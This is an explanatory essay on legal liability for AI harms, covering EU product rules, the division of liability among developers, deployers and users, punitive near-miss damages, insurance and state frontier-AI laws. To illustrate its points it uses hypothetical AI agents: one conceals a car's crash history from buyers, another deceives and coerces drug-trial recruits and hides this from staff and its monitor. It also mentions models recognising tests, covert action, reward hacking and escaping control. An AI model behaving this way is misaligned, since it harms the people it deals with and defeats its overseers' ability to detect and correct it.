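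Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, had published drafts, some of which differed in ways that could matter. Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. Delay matters because private parties generally cannot sue each other on the basis of a directive alone. Britain may follow the EU. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products, with a final report due in late 2027.

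The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault and causation easier to prove in negligence-type claims. It formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) connects the withdrawal with wider doubts about over-regulation. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules, such as the bank customers, must therefore rely mostly on national law.

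### When other people receive the benefits

Supporters of strict liability rely mainly on the two effects that Shavell described: it makes developers consider whether a system is worth releasing at all, and it rewards them for seeking precautions that courts don't know about.

The main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm while other people receive much of the benefit. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for general-purpose models, and Herbosch counts it among the few ways AI poses a distinct problem for tort law. Medical diagnosis is perhaps the best example. Even an excellent diagnostic model will sometimes suggest a plausible but wrong answer, and a patient may die as a result. If the developer pays for every such death but collects little for the lives the model saves, it may restrict or withdraw the service. Doctors generally pay only for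 careless errors, so patients could be left with doctors who make more mistakes than the model.

In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge answered this kind of objection by saying that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, its owner should not use it. This argument is sound only if the earnings reflect the machine's whole value. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, which protect many people besides the buyer. Liability probably drove some vaccines off the American market or reduced their supply, and the industry recovered after legislation shielded manufacturers. But vaccines may be an extreme case, and AI companies can charge subscribers for much of what they provide.

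Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability affects more than the decision to release a model. A developer might sell only to businesses, because some members of the general public will be mentally ill and a conversation with one of them could lead to an expensive claim. The incentive to refuse too often also extends beyond medical questions. A model that teaches programming well will occasionally teach someone who later uses those skills to steal, and a developer that had to pay for the thefts would have a reason to make the model less effective at teaching.

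Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and pay developers separately for the benefits they create. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. In the earlier numerical example, a subsidy of just over $2.8m a year would keep the system in use without changing what the developer spent on safety. But it would not make the model answer more of the useful questions that carry some risk. Only payments for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would do that, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create such a scheme or that officials could run it. If the state instead reimbursed developers after each lawsuit, it would in effect be compensating the victims, which would cost less if they did not have to sue first.

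Narrowing the rule is a more practical answer. Ramakrishnan is open to strict products liability for egregious behaviour, such as encouraging a user's psychotic delusions, on the ground that such behaviour strongly suggests negligence. That reasoning does not justify liability for behaviour that careful developers cannot prevent. A better reason for strict liability here is that the behaviour has no value to anyone. A developer that must pay whenever its agent steals has no new reason to refuse questions about medicine or to teach programming badly.

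The narrower rule would still discourage some useful releases, but a general subsidy is better suited to that problem, because the developer is deciding whether to offer the system at all. The rule would also discourage qualities that make agents useful, such as the persistence that OpenAI wanted in GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that pays for every overstep would probably build a less persistent agent. The objection about outside benefits is weaker here than for medical information, because most of the benefit of a persistent agent goes to the paying customer, and the developer can raise its price to cover the risk.

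## Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users

The business that buys a persistent agent decides what to use it for and how much freedom to give it. If the agent harms someone, the victim may be able to sue two or three parties. Courts have given little guidance on how to divide liability among them. Most tort disputes over AI settle before a judge rules, as the law professor Anat Lior explains in Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025).

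### The cheapest precaution

Economists usually recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, similarly argues that rules work better when they target the actor best placed to prevent a particular harm. For learned behaviour, the candidates are usually the developer, who can change the model's disposition, the deployer, who can change the setting and the agent's permissions, and the user, who can change the request.

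A used-car dealer might use a sales agent that runs on a developer's model and tell it to close as many sales as it can. A buyer asks whether a car has ever been in an accident. The repair record in the agent's files shows a serious crash, but the agent answers no, and the buyer pays $6,000 too much. This happens to ten buyers a year, who lose $60,000 between them.

The developer trained a model that sometimes conceals awkward facts to finish a task. The dealer wrote the instruction and let the agent answer unchecked. The buyer, who is the user here, could have insisted on seeing the record, but buyers don't know that the agent conceals things. An agent is also not much use if buyers have to check its every answer.

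Whether liability should fall on the developer or the dealers depends partly on how many dealers there are. Suppose each dealer could spend $2,000 a year on software that attaches the repair record to every answer about a car's history, while the developer could train the model not to conceal repairs for $1m a year. For 100 dealers, the software would cost $200,000 a year in total, which is less than the training. The training would be cheaper if there were 1,000 dealers, because the software would then cost $2m. It might also make the model more honest when it sells insurance or houses.

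The software's advantage is that it works even if nobody knows how to train the disposition away. Even when a developer cannot suppress the conduct, a deployer may easily be able to prevent it in a particular setting. A liability rule based only on what the developer could do would not account for this.

In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss would attach legal duties to whoever lets an agent act without human review, which here is the dealer. A policy brief from the think tank interface would instead shift responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. It proposes five levels of autonomy, modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles, with liability staying largely with the user at the lowest two. The analogy works best where the manufacturer fixes the level of autonomy, as it does in a car. A dealer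 often chooses how much autonomy its agent has, so a scale based on autonomy alone would let it reduce its liability by choosing more.

In the closest real case, Air Canada, the deployer, had to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about a bereavement discount. California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that this rule also applies to deployers, even those with little insight into how the model works.

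### When developer and deployer can bargain

Whether a court holds the developer or the deployer liable may matter less if the two can negotiate. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published in October 2026, models one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm then decides whether to add training of its own, and the firms compete for customers.

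More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data and β describes how quickly accidents fall as n grows. The cost that more data can reduce is b. Everything else is in a, including the cost of accidents that even a perfectly trained model would cause. In the terms used here, b comes from suppressible conduct, and the accidents counted in a are unsuppressible.

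In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still does some safety training because firms will pay more for a safer model, but it may do too little. The training benefits every firm, and together they would be willing to pay for more of it, but each firm bargains separately and the provider captures only part of the gain in each negotiation. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals.

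An appendix then makes the provider liable as well, which adds a new cost a_p to a and b_p to b. The amount of safety training now depends on the product

(1 − a − a_p − w) × (b + b_p)

where w is the cost of running the model and 1 is the highest price any customer would pay. Liability has two opposing effects. It raises the second bracket, because training now saves more in damages. It also lowers the first bracket, because the product becomes less profitable and the firms sell less of it, so each improvement in safety saves less money.

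Suppose, for illustration, that the first bracket is 0.5 and b is 0.02, so their product is 0.01. A new liability of 0.02 for accidents that training can prevent doubles the product to 0.02. A new liability of 0.05 for accidents that no training can prevent lowers it to 0.009. If accidents fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, and the firms still do some of the training, total safety training rises by about 41 per cent in the first case and falls by about 5 per cent in the second.

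In this model, making the provider pay for unsuppressible harm slightly weakens its effort against suppressible harm. This is only a limited argument against strict liability, because the model leaves out research that might make the unsuppressible harm preventable, and because lower sales may be desirable if the product does more harm than good.

If the law instead only moves an existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees by what it expects to pay, and safety spending and profits stay the same. For example, if the law made the developer pay half of the dealer's $60,000 annual liability, the developer would add $30,000 to the dealer's annual fee. Together they would still owe the same total, so they would have the same reason to reduce it.

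This requires the two companies to bargain over the fee and the firm's own safety training together, as they do in the appendix. A small dealer that accepts standard terms online doesn't bargain. The total that injurers actually pay must also stay the same. If the dealer would have gone bankrupt before paying its victims, moving the liability to the developer increases that total, and so works like a new liability. The paper also covers only fairly minor errors, not catastrophes.

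Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes using contracts to divide liability. AI systems would negotiate terms for each customer, and a developer might accept much more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In return, developers would be shielded from tort claims. The contracts could provide compensation for bystanders, but a reader objected that the liability debate is mainly about injured people who have no contract with the developer. The deceived car buyer, for example, has a contract only with the dealer and had no say in how the dealer and the developer divided the risk.

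### Hilbert's five layers

If the buyer sues both companies, a court needs a way to divide liability between them. Hilbert (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026) proposes tracing the human choices behind an output through five layers. The last column of the table shows how the layers apply to the car dealer.

| Layer | Who makes the choice | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
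| 0. Objective | Investors and the developer | Rewarding the model for finishing tasks |
| 1. Training and alignment | The developer | Examples and scores that made concealment pay |
| 2. Deployment | The provider or deployer | The order to close sales, with no check on answers |
| 3. Use | The user | The buyer's question |
| 4. Care after release | Users and operators | The dealer's response to the first complaint |

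At each layer, the court would ask whether the party made the choice itself, whether that choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility the party therefore bears. The more specific a party's intention, the larger its share. Hilbert gives the example of a chatbot that answers a question about school shootings and then searches for a map of a particular school and for local gun shops. Responsibility shifts from the model's developer towards the company that designed the chat interface, because that company cut the memory between turns and added no safeguards.

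Hilbert would apply joint and several liability where nobody can separate the contributions, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any defendant. Hilbert also recognises that shares are hard to prove when one company supplies the data, another trains the model and a third adapts it. One remedy would copy the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, which requires a contributor that wants to pay less to prove that its share is smaller.

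Dividing liability by intention can give a different answer from dividing it by cost. The dealer's order to close sales is closer to the lie than anything the developer did, so Hilbert's method would probably assign the dealer the larger share. But with 1,000 dealers, the developer could prevent the lies for half what it would cost the dealers. If the dealers pay most of the damages, the developer's incentive to prevent the lies comes mainly from fee negotiations, so it may do too little. But Hilbert's method is easier to use in court, because a judge can read the dealer's instructions but can only estimate what retraining would have cost.

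### When the developer publishes the weights

A developer that hosts its own model can correct it for every deployer at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still issue a better version, but the old copies keep running.

Suppose the dealer downloaded its model, and in March the developer discovers the concealment and publishes a corrected version, which the dealer doesn't install. The developer was probably the cheapest avoider until it published the correction, after which the dealer was. If the dealer had caused the concealment by training the model further on transcripts from its most successful salespeople, the dealer would have been the cheapest avoider from the start. Hilbert would likewise let responsibility for open models move towards deployers and users, provided the developer gives adequate warnings.

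Sometimes no deployer or user will be a suitable defendant. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme by three Harvard researchers that borrows its categories from medieval English animal law. A city government's chatbot is like a Pomeranian, because it has an owner who must answer for it. An open model that thousands of people have copied and modified is more like a fox, which nobody owns and people mostly tolerate. Tolerating such a model is reasonable when the harm is bad coding advice, but much less reasonable when the model helps someone with a weapon.

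A developer's last good opportunity to limit dangerous capabilities comes before it publishes the model's weights, when it can still remove training data, test how easily someone could strip out the safeguards, or keep the weights private. Liability would therefore mostly affect the decision to publish. A developer that gives its model away also cannot pass on the cost of liability through higher fees, as the provider in the market model does.

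Fewer open models would have mixed effects on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that firms relying on an open model would generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider would do it for all of them. However, open models help researchers and increase competition. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the benefits of frontier open models probably outweighed the added risks, but warned that this could change.

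### Shielding developers from claims over misuse

Suppose a salesman at the dealership tells the agent to hide every crash. The salesman can prevent the harm most easily, by not giving the order. This leaves open whether the buyer should also be able to sue the developer.

Ball proposes to protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of AI if they are certified as meeting a heightened standard of care. Private bodies, which the government would license and oversee, would do the certifying. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would remain liable for other harms. For example, a developer could still be sued if its model escaped during testing and began defrauding strangers.

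Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a platform that most other activity depends on, like electricity or the telephone. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Negligence law limits liability to foreseeable harm, but Ball doubts this would protect the maker of a general intelligence, because people could foreseeably use it to commit almost any wrong.

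The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in limiting the liability of the technology start-ups it invests in, proposes a presumption that users are liable for the outputs they prompt in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. A victim could overcome this presumption where the developer was clearly responsible, for instance because it had intentionally designed a product to do wrong. The firm accepts that developers are better placed than users to change a model's design, but argues that a developer trying to bring misuse close to zero would refuse broad categories of request and make its product much less useful.

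The firm also wants each defendant to pay only its own share. Suppose a jury holds the dealer 70 per cent responsible for the buyer's $6,000 loss and the developer 30 per cent, and the dealer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability the developer pays the full $6,000, whereas under the firm's proposal it pays $1,800 and the buyer bears the remaining $4,200. This protects small start-ups from paying for other companies' faults, but it also lets a developer profit from supplying deployers that cannot pay for the harm they do.

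The main reply to both proposals is that whether misuse succeeds depends on how the developer trained and protected the model. Telephone companies don't write fraudsters' scripts and electricity can't refuse a request, but a model can do both, and filters like Anthropic's block most attempted jailbreaks. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which scores for resisting emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0 per cent for Grok 4 to 90 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's scores rose from 8 per cent for GPT-4o to 90 per cent for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77 per cent for GPT-5.4. Hilbert concludes that the scores reflect commercial choices. The fall to 77 per cent could also be an unintended result of training, but a 90-point gap between models is hard to explain by the limits of the technology.

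Liability for the user may also deter very little. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She claims the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. The prospect of damages will not deter someone prepared to commit murder, but it might lead a developer to add a filter. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* uses law and economics to argue that liability belongs primarily with developers.

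Ball's proposal partly answers this objection, because certifiers could require developers to make their systems resist jailbreaks and to monitor for illicit requests. Its effect would depend largely on how strict the certifiers were. Because developers could choose their certifier, certifiers might compete by being lenient, although Ball includes safeguards against this. A certified developer would also not reduce its liability for misuse by doing more than the standard required, so the shield, like negligence law, would give developers only a weak incentive to do new safety research.

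Andreessen Horowitz's presumption is harder to defend for learned behaviour, because an agent does nearly everything in response to some prompt. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes three cases: a person uses an agent purely as a tool, the two plan together, or the agent drifts into harm on its own. The salesman who orders the lie is using the agent as a tool. The dealer who asked only for more sales did not choose deception. The developer did not design the model to deceive either, so the exception the firm gives as an example would not help the buyer. Ball's shield probably wouldn't protect the developer here, since asking an agent to sell cars is not misuse.

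## Harms too large for any developer to pay for

Suppose a developer worth $10bn runs a system that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1tn of harm. The expected harm is $1bn a year. If the harm occurs, the victims can collect at most $10bn, or 1 per cent of their losses, so the developer's expected cost is only $10m a year. A safeguard that cost $50m a year and halved the risk would prevent $500m of expected harm a year but save the developer just $5m. The developer therefore has no financial reason to buy it under either negligence or strict liability. Multiplying the damages would not change this, because the developer could not pay even the original amount.

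Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on its wealth and the size of the harm. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout (2025) judged in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20bn award, but that it would plausibly have bankrupted many of the smaller developers. The worst-case harms are far larger. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn, and adds that someone might use AI to spread a more destructive virus.

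After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no court left to award damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, calls such harms "practically non-compensable", a category that also includes any loss too large for the developer or its insurer to pay. Weil believes that insurance policies currently cover at most around $10bn. At the $10m per life that American regulators use, that would pay for about 1,000 deaths.

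### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting the money earlier, from incidents small enough for the developer to pay for. Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit people for a trial of a risky drug. Few volunteer when it describes the trial honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the staff and from the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1tn catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2bn. The developer and deployer could not have been confident beforehand that the system would fail in such a limited way, so Weil would make them pay the $2bn as punitive damages, $20m to each participant.

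The size of each punitive award depends on how many near misses there are for every catastrophe. If there are 10,000 near misses for each $1tn catastrophe, each one carries $100m of unpaid risk. A person with a $2m injury would then receive $2m in compensation and $100m in punitive damages. The developer in the opening example would expect ten near misses a year and pay $1bn a year in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm. If the $50m safeguard halved both the near misses and the catastrophic risk, it would now save the developer more than $500m a year, so the developer would buy it. If nobody knew of any safeguard, the developer would keep the system in use only if it earned more than about $1bn a year. Near-miss damages can therefore also lead a developer to delay or withdraw a system whose harmful behaviour it cannot suppress.

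Not every injury reveals the same danger. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) sets out a formula for the punitive damages, S, that a particular plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensation expected for harms the developer can pay for. In the example, N is $1bn, C_P is $2m and C_T is $20m. C_P is a tenth of C_T, so the plaintiff receives a tenth of N, or $100m.

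The last fraction measures how closely the injury is connected with the catastrophe. If precautions that halve injuries like the plaintiff's also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average over all the injuries. Suppose an agent causes five of the ten injuries by deceiving its supervisors (E_P = 1) and five by misreading documents (E_P = 0.2). The average is 0.6, so each victim of deception receives about $167m and each victim of a misreading about $33m. The total is still $1bn, but the developer now owes more of it for deception, which is more closely connected with the catastrophe. A developer that prevented half of the injuries without making the catastrophe less likely would save nothing in punitive damages, because the remaining plaintiffs would share the same $1bn.

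Existing American law allows very little of what Weil proposes. One obstacle is that Weil wants punitive damages without proof of malice, after ordinary negligence or even without any fault. Another is the Supreme Court's reluctance to allow punitive damages of ten times the compensation. If they were limited to nine times, the plaintiff with the $2m injury would receive $18m in punitive damages, and the developer would pay for only 18 per cent of the catastrophic risk. In the drug trial, where the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, the developer and deployer would pay only 4.5 per cent of that amount. A limit based on the actual injury reduces punitive damages most when a minor incident reveals a major danger, which is the situation Weil's proposal is meant for.

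Weil does not expect judges to make these changes, since they did not adopt Polinsky and Shavell's similar argument about harms that escape liability. A statute looks more promising because it could remove the malice requirement and influence developers before the first case reached court. By warning companies in advance, it might also address some of the constitutional concern about fair notice. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund to avoid giving one injured person a $100m windfall.

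### If there are no warnings, or the developer removes them

Some dangerous systems may never cause a near miss. Noema describes one that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. A developer that expected its systems to behave this way would expect to pay no punitive damages.

If there were only 100 near misses for each catastrophe, the damages for each near miss would be $10bn, which is everything the developer in the example owns. If there were only ten, the damages would be $100bn each, and the developer could not pay for near misses either. For a company of that size, the remedy works only if near misses are at least a hundred times as common as catastrophes, and preferably much more common.

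Weil answers that the law needs a high probability that each dangerous system will cause a smaller incident before it causes a catastrophe, not a long series of such incidents. In principle, none has to happen, provided developers expect to pay if one does. Such an incident could occur because a system with narrow goals might not care about being caught, or because one with larger ambitions might try to take control and fail. Even if one model would hide its aims perfectly, a slightly different one might not, and a developer can't be sure which its training will produce. But in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), Weil accepts that the mechanism would not work for any catastrophe that is unlikely to give warning.

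Current models show warning signs. OpenAI's o3 still occasionally acted covertly after training against concealment, and the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face may count as a near miss. The proposal therefore suits current systems better than future ones that are more capable of hiding what they do. Warnings may become less frequent as models get better at recognising tests.

The developer may also eliminate the small harms that serve as warnings. In the example, a developer that cut the ten injuries to one would owe the last plaintiff the whole $1bn. If it eliminated that injury too, it would owe nothing, even if the catastrophe were as likely as before. In an online discussion of the proposal, Weil acknowledges this as a "Goodhart problem", meaning a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Weil would respond by giving heavy weight to the connection between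 the small harm and the large one. This directs effort towards the right near misses while some still occur, but if none occur, no plaintiff can receive the damages.

The danger is realistic because the cheapest way to prevent embarrassing incidents may not be the best way to make a model safe. A developer facing large damages for incidents in conversations might do only chat-style safety training, which did not stop the agents in Anthropic's reward-hacking study from misbehaving.

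### Estimating a risk that nobody knows

A court would also need a figure for N. Weil suggests listing the routes by which a system could cause a catastrophe and using tests to estimate, for each route, the probability that the system is capable of it and the probability that it would take it if capable. If both are 1 per cent and the loss would be $1tn, the expected loss from that route is $100m. Adding up the routes gives a minimum, because the list will be incomplete. The court would ask what a reasonable developer could have known when it trained or released the model, and would not treat the accident as proof that the risk had been high.

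The second probability is harder to test. Models can often recognise tests, so the developer's records could support a figure that is far too low. If the jury put the probability of a $1tn catastrophe at one in a million instead of one in 10,000, N would fall from $100m to $1m. Opposing experts could easily disagree by that much.

Weil replies that regulators need the same estimates and have to make them earlier, whereas a jury knows how the system failed. This is only partly convincing. A regulator can require a cheap safeguard without knowing whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million, but a jury has to choose an amount of money. Weil also argues that large jury errors do not distort the incentive as long as they are not biased in one direction. But bankruptcy prevents the errors from cancelling out. If juries are equally likely to award $1bn or $19bn, the average award is $10bn,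 but a developer worth $10bn pays only $5.5bn on average.

Even accurate damages would not deter every harm. *The limits of liability* notes that courts may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country. It also notes that damages have little influence on governments, which matters if governments take over the leading developers. Harms with a long or diffuse chain of causes, such as election interference, are unlikely to give anyone a legal claim.

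### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a similar idea a year earlier. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, its values change, and it escapes its owners' control before they react. Hanson thought this less likely than some others did, and wanted a policy that would help if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. Because the scenario requires so many things to happen together, Hanson expected many incidents in which only some of them did. The owner would be strictly liable for these, would have to carry insurance, and would owe damages of

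D = (M + H) × F^n

H is the harm to the victims, and n is how many of eight aggravating conditions contributed to it. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent monitors, underwent a great change in its values, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. Legislators would choose M and F.

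If M is $1m and F is 2, a $2m injury with none of the conditions costs the owner $3m. With five conditions it costs $96m, close to the punitive damages in the earlier example, and with all eight it costs $768m. Because of M, the owner also pays when nobody is hurt. An incident with five conditions would then cost $32m, whereas under ordinary tort law the owner might owe nothing.

Under Hanson's formula, the jury does not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil told AXRP that Hanson meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that the formula would do so, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury in the drug-trial case could disagree about whether recruiting patients is a wide range of tasks. Weil also finds it arbitrary to give every condition the same weight, though a legislature could adopt a better formula if somebody devised one.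 Another weakness is that the list describes only one kind of disaster. A model that had nearly helped a terrorist make a biological weapon might meet very few of the eight conditions, although the danger could be just as great.

### What compulsory insurance can add

Hanson and Weil would both require developers to buy liability insurance. A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy it voluntarily, because most of the money would go to victims the developer would otherwise never have paid. If the law requires insurance, the developer pays for part of the risk through its annual premium, whether or not an accident happens.

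Requiring insurance has a modest direct effect when the possible loss is very large. Suppose the developer in the opening example has to buy $20bn of cover, which Trout considers about the most that any company can obtain. With a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, the premium must be at least $20m a year. The developer also expects to lose $10m from its own assets, so it now pays for 3 per cent of the risk instead of 1 per cent. The safeguard costs $50m and would save the developer about $15m, so the developer still would not buy it.

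Compulsory insurance may matter more because it gives an outsider a say in whether to release the system. Weil would require more cover for more dangerous capabilities, and a developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. This would restrain even a developer whose managers think the danger is imaginary, because the insurer has to judge the risk for itself. The requirement would also restrain developers before any near miss had occurred.

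The insurer would have to know how likely a large loss is, how much the developer's precautions reduce that likelihood, and whether one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. There have been few AI catastrophes from which to calculate any of this, so insurers would have to study how one might happen. Insurers have sometimes done this well. Trout cites a study that inferred from 1981 nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The leading government study had estimated once in 20,000, and a later review of actual incidents supported the insurers' estimate. But before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5bn, insurers covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge.

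Trout concludes that insurers handle dangers they have identified fairly well, even when the probabilities are uncertain, but do badly with dangers they have not thought of. Reward hacking and concealment are now identified dangers, but the risk changes with every new model, and insurers may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one. They could still base premiums on the scale of a developer's business and the sectors it serves, which would discourage dangerous activity but would not reward better training. Insurers could also require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, as some cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication.

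### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by inspecting customers, adjusting premiums, refusing cover or paying for safety research, and Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks when these measures outweigh it. Insurance can make an industry safer only if something was already making it careless. The case for insurance is strongest for rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, because fear of losing sales does little to prevent those. In studies of pollution that Trout cites, insurance seems to have reduced catastrophes such as oil spills, but for small, frequent pollution it had at best a weak benefit and sometimes made the problem worse.

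Trout used to treat judgment-proofness, a developer's inability to pay for all the harm it causes, as the main problem in AI, but now considers other causes at least as important. Developers are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and competitors can copy much of the safety research that one company pays for. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash at all times. A specialised insurer could help by setting the same minimum standards for every competitor and funding research that all of them could use.

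The details of the legal requirement would largely determine whether this happened. Trout expects little from a rule that made many companies buy about $100m of cover for every kind of AI harm, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy at least about $2bn of cover each against named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, and would not let them use their own subsidiaries as insurers.

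Commercial insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much larger than $500m. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and to threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't. A reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, favours requiring the most ambitious developers to carry between $10bn and $100bn of cover. Without a mutual or pool to provide it, this requirement could amount to a ban on their most advanced systems.

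Insurers can also reduce what they pay without reducing harm, for example by helping customers defend lawsuits. Trout finds this especially likely under negligence, where courts often judge a company by the industry's usual practice. A single insurer for the whole industry would then have a reason to bring every developer up to the usual standard but not to raise that standard, since a higher one would expose its other customers to claims. Insurers have fewer ways to do this under strict liability. However, Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure themselves, leaving them worse off if the gain in safety were smaller than that cost.

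### Sharing the rest of the loss

A $2bn policy covers 0.2 per cent of a $1tn loss. The proposal described on Oxford Law Blogs would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever the responsible company could not pay. If they were worth $300bn together, victims of a $1tn catastrophe could in theory recover 30 per cent of their losses instead of 1 per cent. Each company would also have a reason to watch the others. But a careful company would pay for a careless one's failures, and could do little to prevent them without some power over its competitors' releases.

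In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Developers would pay it a mandatory fee based on the risk they create, much like a tax on dangerous systems. The risk estimates would come from surveys of experts, including the developers, with a payment scheme designed to reward honest answers. Because the fee would not depend on near misses, it could account for the risk from a system that hid its intentions until it acted on them, provided the experts suspected it.

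Nuclear power is the main precedent for combining private insurance with public money. American utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act concentrated liability on the operators, required them to buy insurance, capped their liability and provided government support for larger losses. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers less safe.

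An AI version could make developers strictly liable up to a limit and require them to buy insurance from a similar pool. Weil opposes this. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public can accept the remaining risk, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of a very capable AI system. Weil therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout is more willing to accept a limit if it is high, reasoning that a developer's safety effort hardly changes once possible damages exceed a certain level.

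How much deterrence a limit on liability removes depends on the developer's wealth. A $20bn limit makes no difference to a developer worth $10bn, which could not pay $20bn from its own assets anyway. For a developer worth $400bn, the same limit reduces the maximum payment towards a $1tn catastrophe from 40 per cent of the harm to 2 per cent. A legislature could instead set the limit in proportion to each developer's assets, though the public would still bear whatever the developer and its insurers could not pay.

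## Fines and criminal penalties

Fines and prosecutions don't depend on a victim's willingness to sue. Most of the fines that AI developers now face are for the company's own conduct, such as failing to publish a safety plan. Computer-crime law might also allow punishment for what a model does, and several bills in Congress clearly would. A company has less control over its model's actions than over publishing a plan, because it can't always stop its agent from breaking into someone else's computer.

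### Fines for what the company does

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500m in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

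New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that they will also be able to meet this duty through an equivalent federal rule, if New York approves it. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

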